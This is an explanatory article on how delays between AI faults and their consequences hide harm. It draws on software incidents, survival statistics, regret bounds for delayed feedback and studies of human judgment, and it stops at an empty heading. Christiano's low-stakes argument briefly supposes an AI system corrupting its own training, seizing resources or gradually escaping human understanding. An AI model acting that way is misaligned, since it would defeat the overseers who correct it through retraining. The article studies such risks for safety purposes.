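# Delay between an AI system's failure and its observable consequences

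## The stages between a fault and its correction

An AI system's mistake can cause harm that appears only weeks, months or years later. AI-written code may contain a defect that nobody encounters for six months, and a chatbot's habit of agreeing with people may take just as long to change what one of them believes. Meanwhile, the people who could correct the mistake have no sign of it, so they keep the system running and often build on it. The delay has several parts with different causes, and a small case from open-source software is enough to distinguish them.

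Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, added a function call to the Python code of Firecrawl, a popular tool that turns web pages into text for AI models. The call passed a variable named `cache` that the surrounding method did not define. Python does not look up such a name until it runs the line, so the code loaded normally, but anyone who used that method would get an error. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that a maintainer removed the argument 42 days later. The paper does not report when a user first hit the error, or whether any user did.

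Devin's line was the fault, meaning the wrong action, output or design choice that leads to a later harm. Until somebody ran it, it was a latent fault, which is present but has not yet had a visible effect. The trigger, the condition that turns a latent fault into harm, was a call to that method. Four lags separate a fault from its correction.

| Lag | Runs from | Runs to | In the Firecrawl case |
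|---|---|---|---|
| Onset lag | the fault | the first harm | until a user's program first crashes |
| Detection lag | the first harm | someone noticing it | until someone sees the crash |
| Attribution lag | noticing the harm | identifying the fault that caused it | until someone connects the crash with `cache` |
| Correction lag | identifying the fault | a fix taking effect | until users run the repaired version |

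The onset, detection and attribution lags together make up the feedback delay, the time from a fault to usable knowledge of it. People and learning algorithms that have to improve from results must wait that long, and mathematicians have worked out how much the delay worsens their performance in some settings.

The 42 days are roughly the sum of all four lags, and what would have shortened them depends on how long each lag was. Attribution was probably quick, since Python's error message gives the missing name and the line. If nobody called the method for six weeks, a single test run would have exposed the bug on the first day. If users' programs crashed and no one told the maintainer, the project needed a better channel for reports. If the maintainer knew but was busy, neither a test run nor a better channel would have helped. The maintainer may also have found the fault by reading the code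 before anyone hit the error, in which case the fault stayed latent and there was no onset lag to measure.

Computer engineers have older and more precise terms for the same sequence. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) places an "error", a wrong internal state, between the fault and the failure that a user experiences. It calls a latent fault "dormant" and a trigger, the input that activates the fault, an "activation pattern". The program may overwrite the wrong value or never use it, so many faults never hurt anyone. According to the paper, most of the faults left in large, complex software are "elusive", meaning that they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests and are hard to reproduce. The Firecrawl bug was easier to reproduce because it failed in the same way every time.

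Attribution can take much longer when several faults overlap. In the spring of 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. On 4 March Anthropic had lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut waiting times. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Users soon found the agent less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, however, engineers had shipped a second change, meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive", in the words of Anthropic's account that Willison (2026) quoted. These two changes and a third each affected a different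 slice of traffic on its own schedule, so users described wildly different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). No single date or feature would have fitted all the complaints. Anthropic had fixed all three faults by 20 April.

### Why a quiet record is weak evidence of safety

Suppose a company releases an AI system and records no harmful incidents in the first three months. If the harms of such a system typically take a year to appear, that record is about equally probable whether the system is dangerous or safe, so it barely helps to tell which. It is good evidence about harms that surface within three months, but almost none about harms that take longer.

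Medical statisticians meet this problem in nearly every trial. They call it censoring, which means that observation ends before an outcome has had time to appear. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) illustrates it with 825 ovarian cancer patients at an Edinburgh hospital who were diagnosed between January 1990 and December 1999. Follow-up ended in December 2000, so the earliest patients could be followed for almost eleven years and the latest for only one. If one of the latest patients was alive at the end, the researchers knew only that she had survived for at least a year. Recording her survival time as one year would understate it, and leaving her out would discard the fact that she survived that year.

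The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method. It multiplies the chances of getting through successive stretches of time, and in each stretch it counts only the individuals still under observation:

$$S(t_j) = S(t_{j-1})\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Here $S(t_j)$ is the probability of getting past time $t_j$ without the event, $n_j$ is the number at risk just before $t_j$, and $d_j$ is the number that have the event then. Suppose there are 200 known software defects, 100 of them six months old and 100 three months old. Ten from each group cause harm in their first three months, and 18 of the 90 remaining older ones do so in the next three. A raw count gives 38 out of 200, or 19%. The method gives $1 - \frac{180}{200} \times \frac{72}{90}$, or 28% by the age of six months. The raw count is lower because it includes the younger defects, which have not yet reached months four to six.

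This works only if the people who are no longer observed face the same risk as those who still are. Clark and colleagues give the counterexample of patients who leave a trial because the drug is poisoning them. Something similar could easily happen with an AI product, because users it has harmed may stop using it.

Delays are harder to measure for latent faults than for the patients in Edinburgh, because the doctors had a list of their patients but nobody has a list of the faults that have not surfaced. Statisticians call data right-truncated when a case enters it only after its outcome has occurred. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an example from early 2020, when the estimated average time from Covid infection to symptoms rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after analysts corrected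 for people who were infected but not yet ill. The uncorrected estimate suggested that a 10-day quarantine would catch 99% of cases, while the corrected estimate suggested that 14 days were needed.

Truncation also distorts trends. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* warns that recent infections look fewer than they are until the reports come in. For the same reason, a chart of AI incidents by the date of the underlying fault would tend to dip for the most recent dates, even if the systems were getting no safer.

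Some harms are never recorded. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 cases, depends on journalists' reports. Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the database can hardly capture harms that do not occur as separate events, such as the effect of overreliance on AI in education.

### How many faults can be waiting

Two calculations give a feel for the sizes involved. The inputs are round numbers for illustration and describe no particular system.

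Little's law, a theorem about queues, states that the average number of items in a system equals the average rate at which they arrive times the average time each one spends there, $L = \lambda W$. Let the items be faults that nobody knows about. A fault arrives when the AI system makes it and leaves when someone learns of it. With 200 new faults a week and an average feedback delay of 26 weeks,

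$$L = 200 \times 26 = 5{,}200$$

faults are waiting at any time. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains the law by a simple physical fact: an item that is in the queue is also accumulating waiting time. Add up the undiscovered faults week by week and the total is a number of fault-weeks. Divided by the weeks, it gives the average stock, and divided by the faults, the average delay. Nothing in the argument requires faults to arrive steadily or to surface in the order in which they arose.

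If a system starts with no faults, gains 200 a week, and every fault takes exactly 26 weeks to surface, then at the end of week 26 it has 5,200 faults and an empty incident log. After that, discoveries come in at 200 a week, just as they would if the delay were two weeks and only 400 faults were waiting. A steady weekly count of discoveries therefore indicates how fast faults were entering some time ago, but not how many are waiting now.

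$W$, the average delay, is the hardest input to estimate. Little also proves a version of the law that holds exactly over a limited period, but it counts only the waiting within that period. In the first 26 weeks of the example, the stock climbs from zero to 5,200 and averages 2,600, and by the end the average fault has waited 13 weeks. These figures satisfy the law, since 200 × 13 = 2,600, but the real delay is 26 weeks, so an analyst who used 13 would underestimate it by half. An average over discovered faults has a similar bias, because the faults still hidden tend to be those with longer delays. Estimates of the stock based on such figures are probably too low.

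Growth makes the picture worse. Suppose that use of a system doubles every six months, that faults arise in proportion to use, and that each one surfaces after exactly 12 months. The faults visible today are those that the system made at least a year ago. A year is two doublings, so the total back then was a quarter of today's total, and three quarters of all faults made so far are still out of sight. For a delay $D$ and a doubling time $T$ the visible share is

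$$2^{-D/T}$$

With doubling every three months it falls to one sixteenth.

A developer who divided the known faults by total use would get a failure rate four times too low. That rate would hold steady as long as growth continued, which could reassure the developer. If the developer then withdrew the system, the number of known faults would still quadruple over the following year.

Real delays vary, and when faults are growing in number, short delays are overrepresented among the known ones. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* explains that in a growing outbreak a larger share of cases is recent, and recent cases get into the data only if their stay was short. Charniga and colleagues report that ignoring this can make the average delay look up to 50% too short in a fast-growing epidemic. The error is larger when delays differ more widely. Suppose faults still double every six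 months, but half surface at once and half after 24 months, so that the true average delay is still 12 months. About 53% of all faults are then visible, and 94% of those surfaced at once, so the average delay among known faults is about 1.4 months instead of 12.

### Late, unnoticed and unrecognised harm

A fault with a long onset lag has done no harm yet, so even a thorough search for harm will not find it. But harm may also be happening without being recorded. From 5 August to 4 September 2025, a bug degraded a small percentage of the answers from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2025). The onset lag was practically zero. In a later post, Willison quoted the company as saying that its own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access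 to the conversations they needed to reproduce such bugs. Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignaled failure, meaning that the service goes wrong and no mechanism gives a warning. Better monitoring can shorten this kind of delay immediately because the evidence already exists.

People can also see evidence of a failure without recognizing it as one. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a user who gets a poor one has little to compare it with. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts that some users got visibly worse answers that August, but the problem was first mistaken for normal variation and only later traced to three separate bugs. Anthropic announced on 12 September in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes.

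Hoffmann describes a much graver case. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition software to catch people who sat English tests in place of visa applicants in the United Kingdom. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. ETS declared a result invalid only if two members of staff agreed, which they did for more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations. Any single flag may have looked plausible to a reviewer, but the overall rate was absurd, and nobody seems to have examined the decisions as a whole. More recordings or a longer wait would not have helped.

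How quickly a fault is corrected also depends heavily on who notices the failure. When Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for people with disabilities, many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed, and they complained. By the definitions above, the detection lag was short. But neither the state agency nor the software's vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the program. It had mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and had miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the beneficiaries.

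## What mathematics says about correcting errors from late feedback

Even if someone notices every fault and traces it correctly, late discovery does harm because the system keeps making decisions in the meantime. Researchers in online learning theory have worked out how large that harm is. They study a learner that makes a long series of decisions and gets feedback on each, such as a recommendation system that picks an article for every visitor to a website.

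Their usual measure of performance is regret, the total loss of the learner compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. If $\ell_t(a)$ is the loss from choosing option $a$ in round $t$, and $a_t$ is the learner's actual choice, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a)$$

Suppose the site has 10,000 visitors and the best single article would have bored 3,000 of them. A system that bored 3,100 has a regret of 100. Some regret is unavoidable, since the learner has to find out which option is best. With a good algorithm, regret typically grows like $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of decisions. It reaches about 100 after 10,000 decisions and 1,000 after a million, so the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero.

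### Where delay multiplies regret and where it adds

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds to regret in stochastic problems and multiplies it in adversarial ones. In a stochastic problem, each option's losses are random draws from a fixed distribution. In an adversarial problem, the losses can follow any sequence, including one that an opponent picks to hurt the learner.

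For the adversarial case they take an algorithm designed for immediate feedback and run several copies of it. A copy makes one decision and then sits idle until the result is in, while other copies decide. With a constant delay of $\tau$ rounds, $\tau+1$ copies are enough, and none of them ever has to decide with a result outstanding. But each copy learns only from its own share of the decisions. If the original algorithm has a regret of at most $f(n)$ over $n$ decisions, the copies together have at most

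$$(\tau+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{n}{\tau+1}\right)$$

which for $f(n)=\sqrt{n}$ comes to $\sqrt{(\tau+1)n}$. With 10,000 decisions and a delay of 100, there are 101 copies. Each makes about 99 decisions at a regret of about 10, and the total is about 1,000, ten times the figure without delay. (These figures leave out constant factors, as do those below.)

An opponent can force a loss of this size by changing the losses only between blocks of 101 decisions, so that each block ends before the learner sees its first result. This shows that the bound is tight if the learner eventually sees the losses of all the options. Joulani and his co-authors had no matching proof for learners that see only the loss of the option they chose.

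In a stochastic problem, an old result is as informative about an option as a new one. The algorithm can therefore use results in whatever order they arrive, and the only extra cost comes from poor choices it makes while waiting. The bound is the regret without delay plus

$$\sum_i \Delta_i\, G_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much worse option $i$ is than the best one, and $G_i$ is the expected peak number of its results outstanding at any one time. With a single poor option and losses between 0 and 1, a delay of 100 adds at most 100. The difference between the two cases widens as the decisions accumulate:

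| Setting | Regret after 10,000 decisions | After 1,000,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 100 | 1,000 |
| Stochastic, delay of 100 | 200 | 1,100 |
| Adversarial, delay of 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A deployed AI system probably falls somewhere between the stochastic and adversarial cases. A bug that affects a steady share of requests is close to stochastic, but users change their habits and attackers look for weak points.

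### Sharper bounds since 2013

In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. Earlier methods for the adversarial version had a regret of order $\sqrt{(d+1)KT}$, where $K$ is the number of options and $d$ the delay. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016) lowered this to $\sqrt{(K+d)T}$ and proved that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. With ten options and the same delay of 100, regret over 10,000 decisions falls from about 3,200 to about 1,050. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) gives one algorithm that is close to optimal in both adversarial and stochastic problems, which helps a developer who does not know which kind they face.

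Other results improve the bounds when delays are uneven. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 decisions take 5,000 rounds to report back and the rest report at once. A bound based on the longest delay, $\sqrt{T d_{\max}}$, allows a regret of about 7,100. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) recovers a bound of order $\sqrt{T}+\sqrt{d_{\text{tot}}}$, where $d_{\text{tot}}$ is the sum of all delays, which gives about 800. Its algorithm can also skip the very late results and count each as a loss of at most 1, for a total of about 200. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) shows that in stochastic problems the extra regret depends on the median delay, not the mean. But skipping the most delayed results adds little regret only because the theory caps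 every loss, and in AI safety the harms that take longest to appear may be the ones that matter most.

Delay raises regret by the largest factor in problems that are otherwise easy. If the loss curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola, a learner with immediate feedback can hold its regret to about $\ln T$, or 9 after 10,000 decisions. Ryabchenko and colleagues, surveying earlier results, give the optimal rate under a fixed delay $d$ as $(d+1)\ln T$. For a delay of 100, that is about 930, which is hardly better than the general case. In *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026) developed one algorithm that comes close to the best known rates for both kinds of loss without needing to be told in advance which kind applies.

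*Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, November 2026) gives an algorithm for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The delays can vary, and neither player knows them beforehand. A player who uses the algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T+d_{\text{tot}}}$ against any opponent, and only $\sigma_{\max}+1$ if the opponent uses it too, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest number of results outstanding at once. With a constant delay of 100, the lower rate is about 100 however long the game lasts. Fast algorithms of this type predict the next loss from recent ones, and even a one-round delay can ruin the prediction because the newest feedback then concerns an old move. To handle this, the new algorithm keeps each update close to several past moves instead of only the latest. Both rates are optimal, but the lower one requires an opponent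 who learns in the same predictable way.

These results compare the learner with the best fixed choice, which is a poor standard if the best choice changes. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (2026) compares the learner with a moving target instead, and its bound holds over any stretch of time. The bound contains a square root, under which the distance the target moves is multiplied by the sum of the elapsed time and the total delay, so late feedback raises the bound more when the target moves quickly.

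### Christiano's low-stakes argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied a regret bound to AI safety in 2021. He argued that when a few decisions by an AI system cannot do much damage, developers who can score decisions well do not need to foresee every situation the system will meet, because retraining will correct its mistakes soon enough.

The argument uses two quantities. The latency $k$ is the number of decisions before retraining catches up: developers can train on everything up to decision $t$ before the system makes decision $t+k$. If the scores depend on real outcomes, $k$ has to cover both the feedback delay and the correction lag. The damage bound $\rho$ is the most that one decision can cost, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. So $\rho k$ is roughly the damage that the system can do before retraining takes hold. The argument then runs as follows:

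1. Score each decision by the expected value of the future that follows it, if the system acts as an aligned one (one that does what its developers intend) from the next decision on.
2. The value left after decision $t$ is the value with which decision $t+1$ begins. The intermediate values therefore cancel, and the total shortfall compared with an aligned system is the sum of the shortfalls at single decisions, none of them larger than $\rho$.
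3. That sum is a regret. Developers can reduce it by gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each scored decision. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, the shortfall stays within the target of $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$.
4. Because $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per decision tends to zero.

Suppose a coding agent has to work in a programming language that was rare in its training. It may do badly for a while, but the developers can score its work in that language and retrain it. This assumes that the mistakes it makes in the meantime are tolerable, and that it cannot quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources.

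Neural networks do not have convex losses, so step 3 is not a proof for them. Christiano admits this, but argues that gradient descent's failures to find the best model should hinder aligned and unaligned models alike, and that the experiments he knew of broadly fitted the theory. These arguments are plausible, but they are weaker support than a theorem.

#### How the target depends on the delay

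Christiano's target grows in proportion to the latency $k$, while the standard adversarial bound for convex losses grows only with its square root. For 10,000 decisions and a latency of 100, the target allows a shortfall of $10{,}000\rho$, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall over 10,000 decisions cannot exceed that amount. The standard bound gives about $1{,}000\rho$.

The difference is large at realistic delays. Take a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day and learns from each after 180 days, so that $k$ is 180,000. A shortfall of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ is below the worst case only once $T$ exceeds $k^2$, which takes almost 90,000 years. The standard bound falls below the worst case after about six months, but it guarantees an average shortfall of a tenth of $\rho$ only after about 50 years. For a stochastic problem with two options, five years are enough.

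Christiano worked through only the case $k=1$ and thought larger values were basically the same. For convex losses he was right in that the standard methods beat his target. The quantity $\rho k$ is still the right number for judging whether a situation is low-stakes, because no algorithm can learn anything from the first $k$ decisions until they are over.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might keep both $\rho$ and $k$ small. In its example, an AI agent does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The isolation limits $\rho$, and continued training during deployment limits $k$. The argument also requires the assumption that the system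 is not extremely superhuman, since it can still influence people through what it writes.

#### Outcomes that take years, and harm in small pieces

Christiano himself raised a difficulty with step 1, because the best decision may depend on facts that give no feedback for years. He replied that the system need not match an aligned one on every actual outcome, but should do as well in expectation, by the best judgement available at the time. He did not think this changed the basic picture.

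In practice, the reply means replacing the outcome with a forecast, which makes $k$ short again but leaves the forecast's own errors uncorrected. If the forecast overlooks a harm of 0.01 in every decision, retraining will not remove that harm, because the scores do not include it. After 10,000 decisions the hidden loss is 100, about the same as the ordinary regret without delay. After a million decisions it is 10,000, about ten times the ordinary regret. Only the real outcomes, which still take years to arrive, can expose the error.

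Christiano also cautions that low stakes do not make a situation safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days and happens in tiny steps. If people cannot understand what an AI system is doing, their position could still gradually deteriorate, as in the loss-of-control scenarios covered in a later section. He argues that this is why the low-stakes problem is worth solving. The remaining danger comes from the scoring, which researchers can work on without also solving the problem of sudden catastrophes.

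That answer seems right as a way to divide up research, but it does little to reassure anyone running a system today. The bound limits each piece to $\rho$, but $T$ undetected pieces can add up to $\rho T$. If nobody can recognise a piece as harmful, no useful feedback on it ever arrives, so retraining can't correct it.

### How delay causes overcorrection

A learner can also do harm by reacting too strongly to late feedback. Suppose a company finds its chatbot too cautious and makes it bolder every month, going by figures that are six months old. For half a year the figures show no improvement, so the company keeps pushing, and the chatbot ends up too bold. The simplest model of this is

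$$x'(t) = -g\,x(t-\tau)$$

where $x$ is the deviation from the target, $\tau$ is the delay, and $g$ is the strength of the correction, as a share of the reported deviation per month. The table starts from a deviation of 100 that had been constant until the corrections began, with a delay of six months.

| Correction per month | $g\tau$ | Deviation after 6 months | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
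| 6% | 0.36 | 64 | It falls steadily towards zero |
| 20% | 1.2 | −20 | It reaches −70 after 11 months, then the swings die out |
| 30% | 1.8 | −80 | It reaches −130 after about 9 months, and the swings keep growing |

The deviation dies out only if $g\tau$ is below $\pi/2$, and it does so without oscillating only if $g\tau$ is at most $1/e$. Haskovec (2020) gives these thresholds for $g=1$ in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, and changing the time unit extends them to any $g$. With a six-month delay, the limits on $g$ are about 0.26 and 0.06 per month.

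Both thresholds come from substituting trial solutions into the equation. A steady decline $e^{-\lambda t}$ fits only if $g\tau = \lambda\tau e^{-\lambda\tau}$, and the right-hand side is never larger than $1/e$. A steady wave fits if its period is four times the delay, as *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) also notes, and this happens at $g\tau=\pi/2$. The chatbot would then swing from too cautious to too bold and back every two years.

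At the $1/e$ limit, the deviation eventually shrinks by about 63% per delay, and in this model no other correction strength makes it settle faster in the long run. The company could do better by allowing for corrections whose effects are not yet visible, but it would then need a good estimate of what each correction does.

Variable delays change the limits. If delays follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones, oscillation begins when $g$ times the average delay exceeds 1/4. For an average delay of six months, that means $g$ above about 0.04 per month. The swings always die out, though, because some results come back almost at once. Learning algorithms also need to make smaller corrections when feedback is late. The one in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* divides its learning rate by a multiple of $d+1$.

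### What the guarantees assume

All the regret bounds require feedback to arrive eventually, or at least often enough. Bistritz, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *No Weighted-Regret Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delays*, show that each result that never arrives can add a full unit to the bound. If the delay of decision $t$ grows like $t\log t$, so that feedback on the thousandth decision takes about 6,900 rounds to arrive, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$ for any algorithm, and the learner may never catch up.

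Missing results do less harm in stochastic problems, provided that they go missing at random. If results arrive with probability $p$, regret rises only by a factor of about $1/p$. But Lancewicki and colleagues point out that delay often depends on the outcome, as when some side effects of a treatment take longer than others to surface. The early record is then biased, and a worse option can look better than the best one. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) shows that learning breaks down roughly when the missing share of a poor option's reports reaches the gap in quality between that option and the best one. Suppose one AI system succeeds in 90% of cases and another in 80%, and reports never arrive for 10% of the second system's cases, all of them failures. Someone who sees only the reports can't rule out that the missing cases were successes, which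 would make the two systems equally good.

The bounds also hold only if losses are limited in size and leave the learner able to continue. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every kind of behaviour and rely on being able to recover from each mistake. If some mistakes are irreparable, a low average loss means little. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe at each decision has a 63% chance of at least one over 10,000 decisions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore aims for total regret, not just average regret, to shrink towards zero as the planned number of decisions grows.

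Plaut and colleagues prove that in general any algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, an algorithm can ask less and less often and still do nearly as well as the mentor. Asking the mentor avoids the problem of delay because the advice comes before the action.

Most of the bounds assume that the learner can match each outcome to the decision that caused it. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. In its model, the loss from each decision spreads over up to $d+1$ rounds, and the learner sees only the total for each round. The best possible regret rises from $\sqrt{(d+K)T}$ to about $\sqrt{(d+1)KT}$, or from 1,050 to 3,200 in the example with ten options. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous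 Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) reports that in stochastic problems the extra regret remains additive if the learner knows the expected delay.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues propose repeating the same choice for at least $2d+1$ rounds and learning only from the last $d+1$, when earlier choices no longer affect the results. For an AI product whose effects last up to six months, that would mean leaving each version unchanged for about a year. Anthropic, by contrast, made the first two of its three overlapping changes to Claude Code within about three weeks of each other.

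## How people learn when results arrive late

Engineers who review AI-written code and moderators who check an AI system's decisions also have to learn from late results. Unlike the algorithms in regret theory, they don't keep an exact tally of decisions and losses. They often rely on intuition, a quick sense that something looks right or wrong, and its reliability depends on the quality of their experience.

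### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgments are wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions were often right. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The situation must offer cues that are reliably connected to what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

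Nurses in intensive care units for newborns have both reliable cues and rapid feedback. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they could not say how, but when researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses described a range of signs, some of them new to the medical literature. Stock traders also get rapid feedback, but they lack reliable cues because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

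Late results mostly affect the second condition. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) call an environment kind if feedback is accurate, plentiful and linked to the judgment it concerns. In a wicked environment, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. A meteorologist who forecasts rain for tomorrow knows by tomorrow night whether she was right. In a passage quoted in Learning Spy's *is teaching a wicked game*, Hogarth contrasts her with an emergency room physician. The physician also knows a great deal, but he has to decide quickly and may never hear what became of a patient he sent home.

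Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. In the early 20th century, a New York doctor became known for recognising typhoid at a very early stage. He felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands and predicted that they would develop the disease. His predictions always came true because he was infecting the patients, and every new case made him more confident.

A more common problem is that some results never appear. Hogarth and his co-authors imagine a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores, and so never sees how the others would have performed. If the new employees also get excellent mentors, their success will make the test look better than it is. Hiring more people in the same way would not correct either error.

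### Experiments with delayed effects

A company that corrects its chatbot every month can overshoot if it forgets the corrections that have not yet taken effect. John Sterman of MIT tested whether people make this mistake when they can see the pending corrections.

In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, Sterman (1989) had 49 people, including MIT students, economists and several company presidents, manage a simulated industry that builds capital equipment. Each turn they ordered new capacity, which arrived after a construction delay, and the screen showed every quantity, including the orders still on the way. In the third turn, outside demand rose from 450 to 500 units and stayed there. The score was the average gap between the capacity they had and the capacity they needed. The best possible strategy restores balance five turns after the change and scores 19. The participants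 averaged 591, or 432 without the worst result, and only four restored balance within the 36 turns.

A simple rule explained most of their orders:

$$\text{orders} = L + \alpha\left[(S^* - S) + \beta\,(P^* - P)\right]$$

$L$ is the expected loss of stock, $S$ the stock and $S^*$ its target, $P$ the amount on order and $P^*$ the amount that should be on order. $\alpha$ measures how strongly the person reacts, and $\beta$ is the share of pending orders they take into account. Suppose a warehouse is 30 cases short, deliveries take three weeks and $\alpha$ is two thirds. With $\beta = 0$, the manager orders 20 extra cases a week for three weeks, a total of 60, which is twice the shortage. With $\beta = 1$, the extra orders are 20, 7 and 2 cases. For 27 of the 49 participants, Sterman could not distinguish the response to pending orders from zero.

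The beer game adds other people. In the version analysed in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery, and pay for every case they store or fail to deliver. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5 and eight a week from then on, but only the retailer sees this. In 11 games with 44 players, costs averaged ten times what the same rule achieves with well-chosen values. Breweries' orders peaked at 32 cases on average, and the average $\beta$ was 0.34. Sterman had discarded most of about four dozen games because of bookkeeping errors. This slightly biased the sample towards better players, so typical results are probably worse.

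Afterwards the players sketched what they thought the customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that climbed to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. The players blamed the customers for swings that their own orders had caused, and many wanted better forecasts of demand. They detected the harm within weeks but attributed it to the wrong fault, so more experience would not necessarily have helped.

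These experiments do not isolate the effect of delay, because the players' orders also changed the conditions they faced. Diehl (1989) varied delay and this feedback separately in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*. In his interim results, stronger feedback from people's actions worsened performance, but the length of the delay had no demonstrable effect. Later researchers, however, count *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) among the many experiments in which delay harmed performance.

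Delay also affects which strategies people choose. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* reports that in an experiment with a simulated service firm, longer delays drew people towards options with quick returns, even when these were far from the best, and most of them ended up with the same inefficient strategy. Random noise in the results hurt learning only when delays were short. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2020) found that managers trusted their prior beliefs more than other participants did, and therefore did worse when the task did not fit those beliefs.

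Delaying feedback by only a few seconds impairs some kinds of learning. Todd Maddox, Gregory Ashby and Corey Bohil reported in 2003 that people who sorted simple patterns by a rule they could put into words learned equally well with immediate and delayed feedback. When the correct answer depended on a combination of features that was hard to put into words, the delay made people less accurate, and more of them fell back on simple rules. Later experiments found that the effect depends on what people see during the wait, and these delays were far shorter than six months. Still, the result suggests that late feedback impairs intuitive learning more than the learning of explicit rules.

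### Why confidence can grow while accuracy does not

A hypothetical reviewer approves 50 AI-written changes a week, 3% of which contain a latent fault that surfaces after exactly 26 weeks. By the end of week 26, the reviewer has approved 1,300 changes, including 39 with faults, and has seen no failures. A standard rule of thumb puts the failure rate, with 95% confidence, below three divided by the number of clean cases. After one week this limit is 6%, and the real rate is indeed below it. After 26 weeks the limit is 0.23%, about a thirteenth of the real rate. The reviewer has become more confident without getting better at reviewing, because the rule counts changes as successes before their results are known.

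Kahneman and Klein describe a second cause, which they call fractionated expertise. Psychotherapists and financial analysts get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, and some of the confidence this gives them carries over to long-term judgments, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A code reviewer is in much the same position, because she learns within minutes whether a change passes its tests but may wait months to learn whether it was sound.

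People's confidence also depends heavily on whether the evidence is consistent, even if it is weak. An AI system may write a function, its tests and a summary of both, all based on the same misunderstanding. Their agreement can make a reviewer more confident, although together they amount to only one independent piece of evidence.

Kahneman had experienced this kind of confidence himself. As a young man in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate.

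### People who approve AI output

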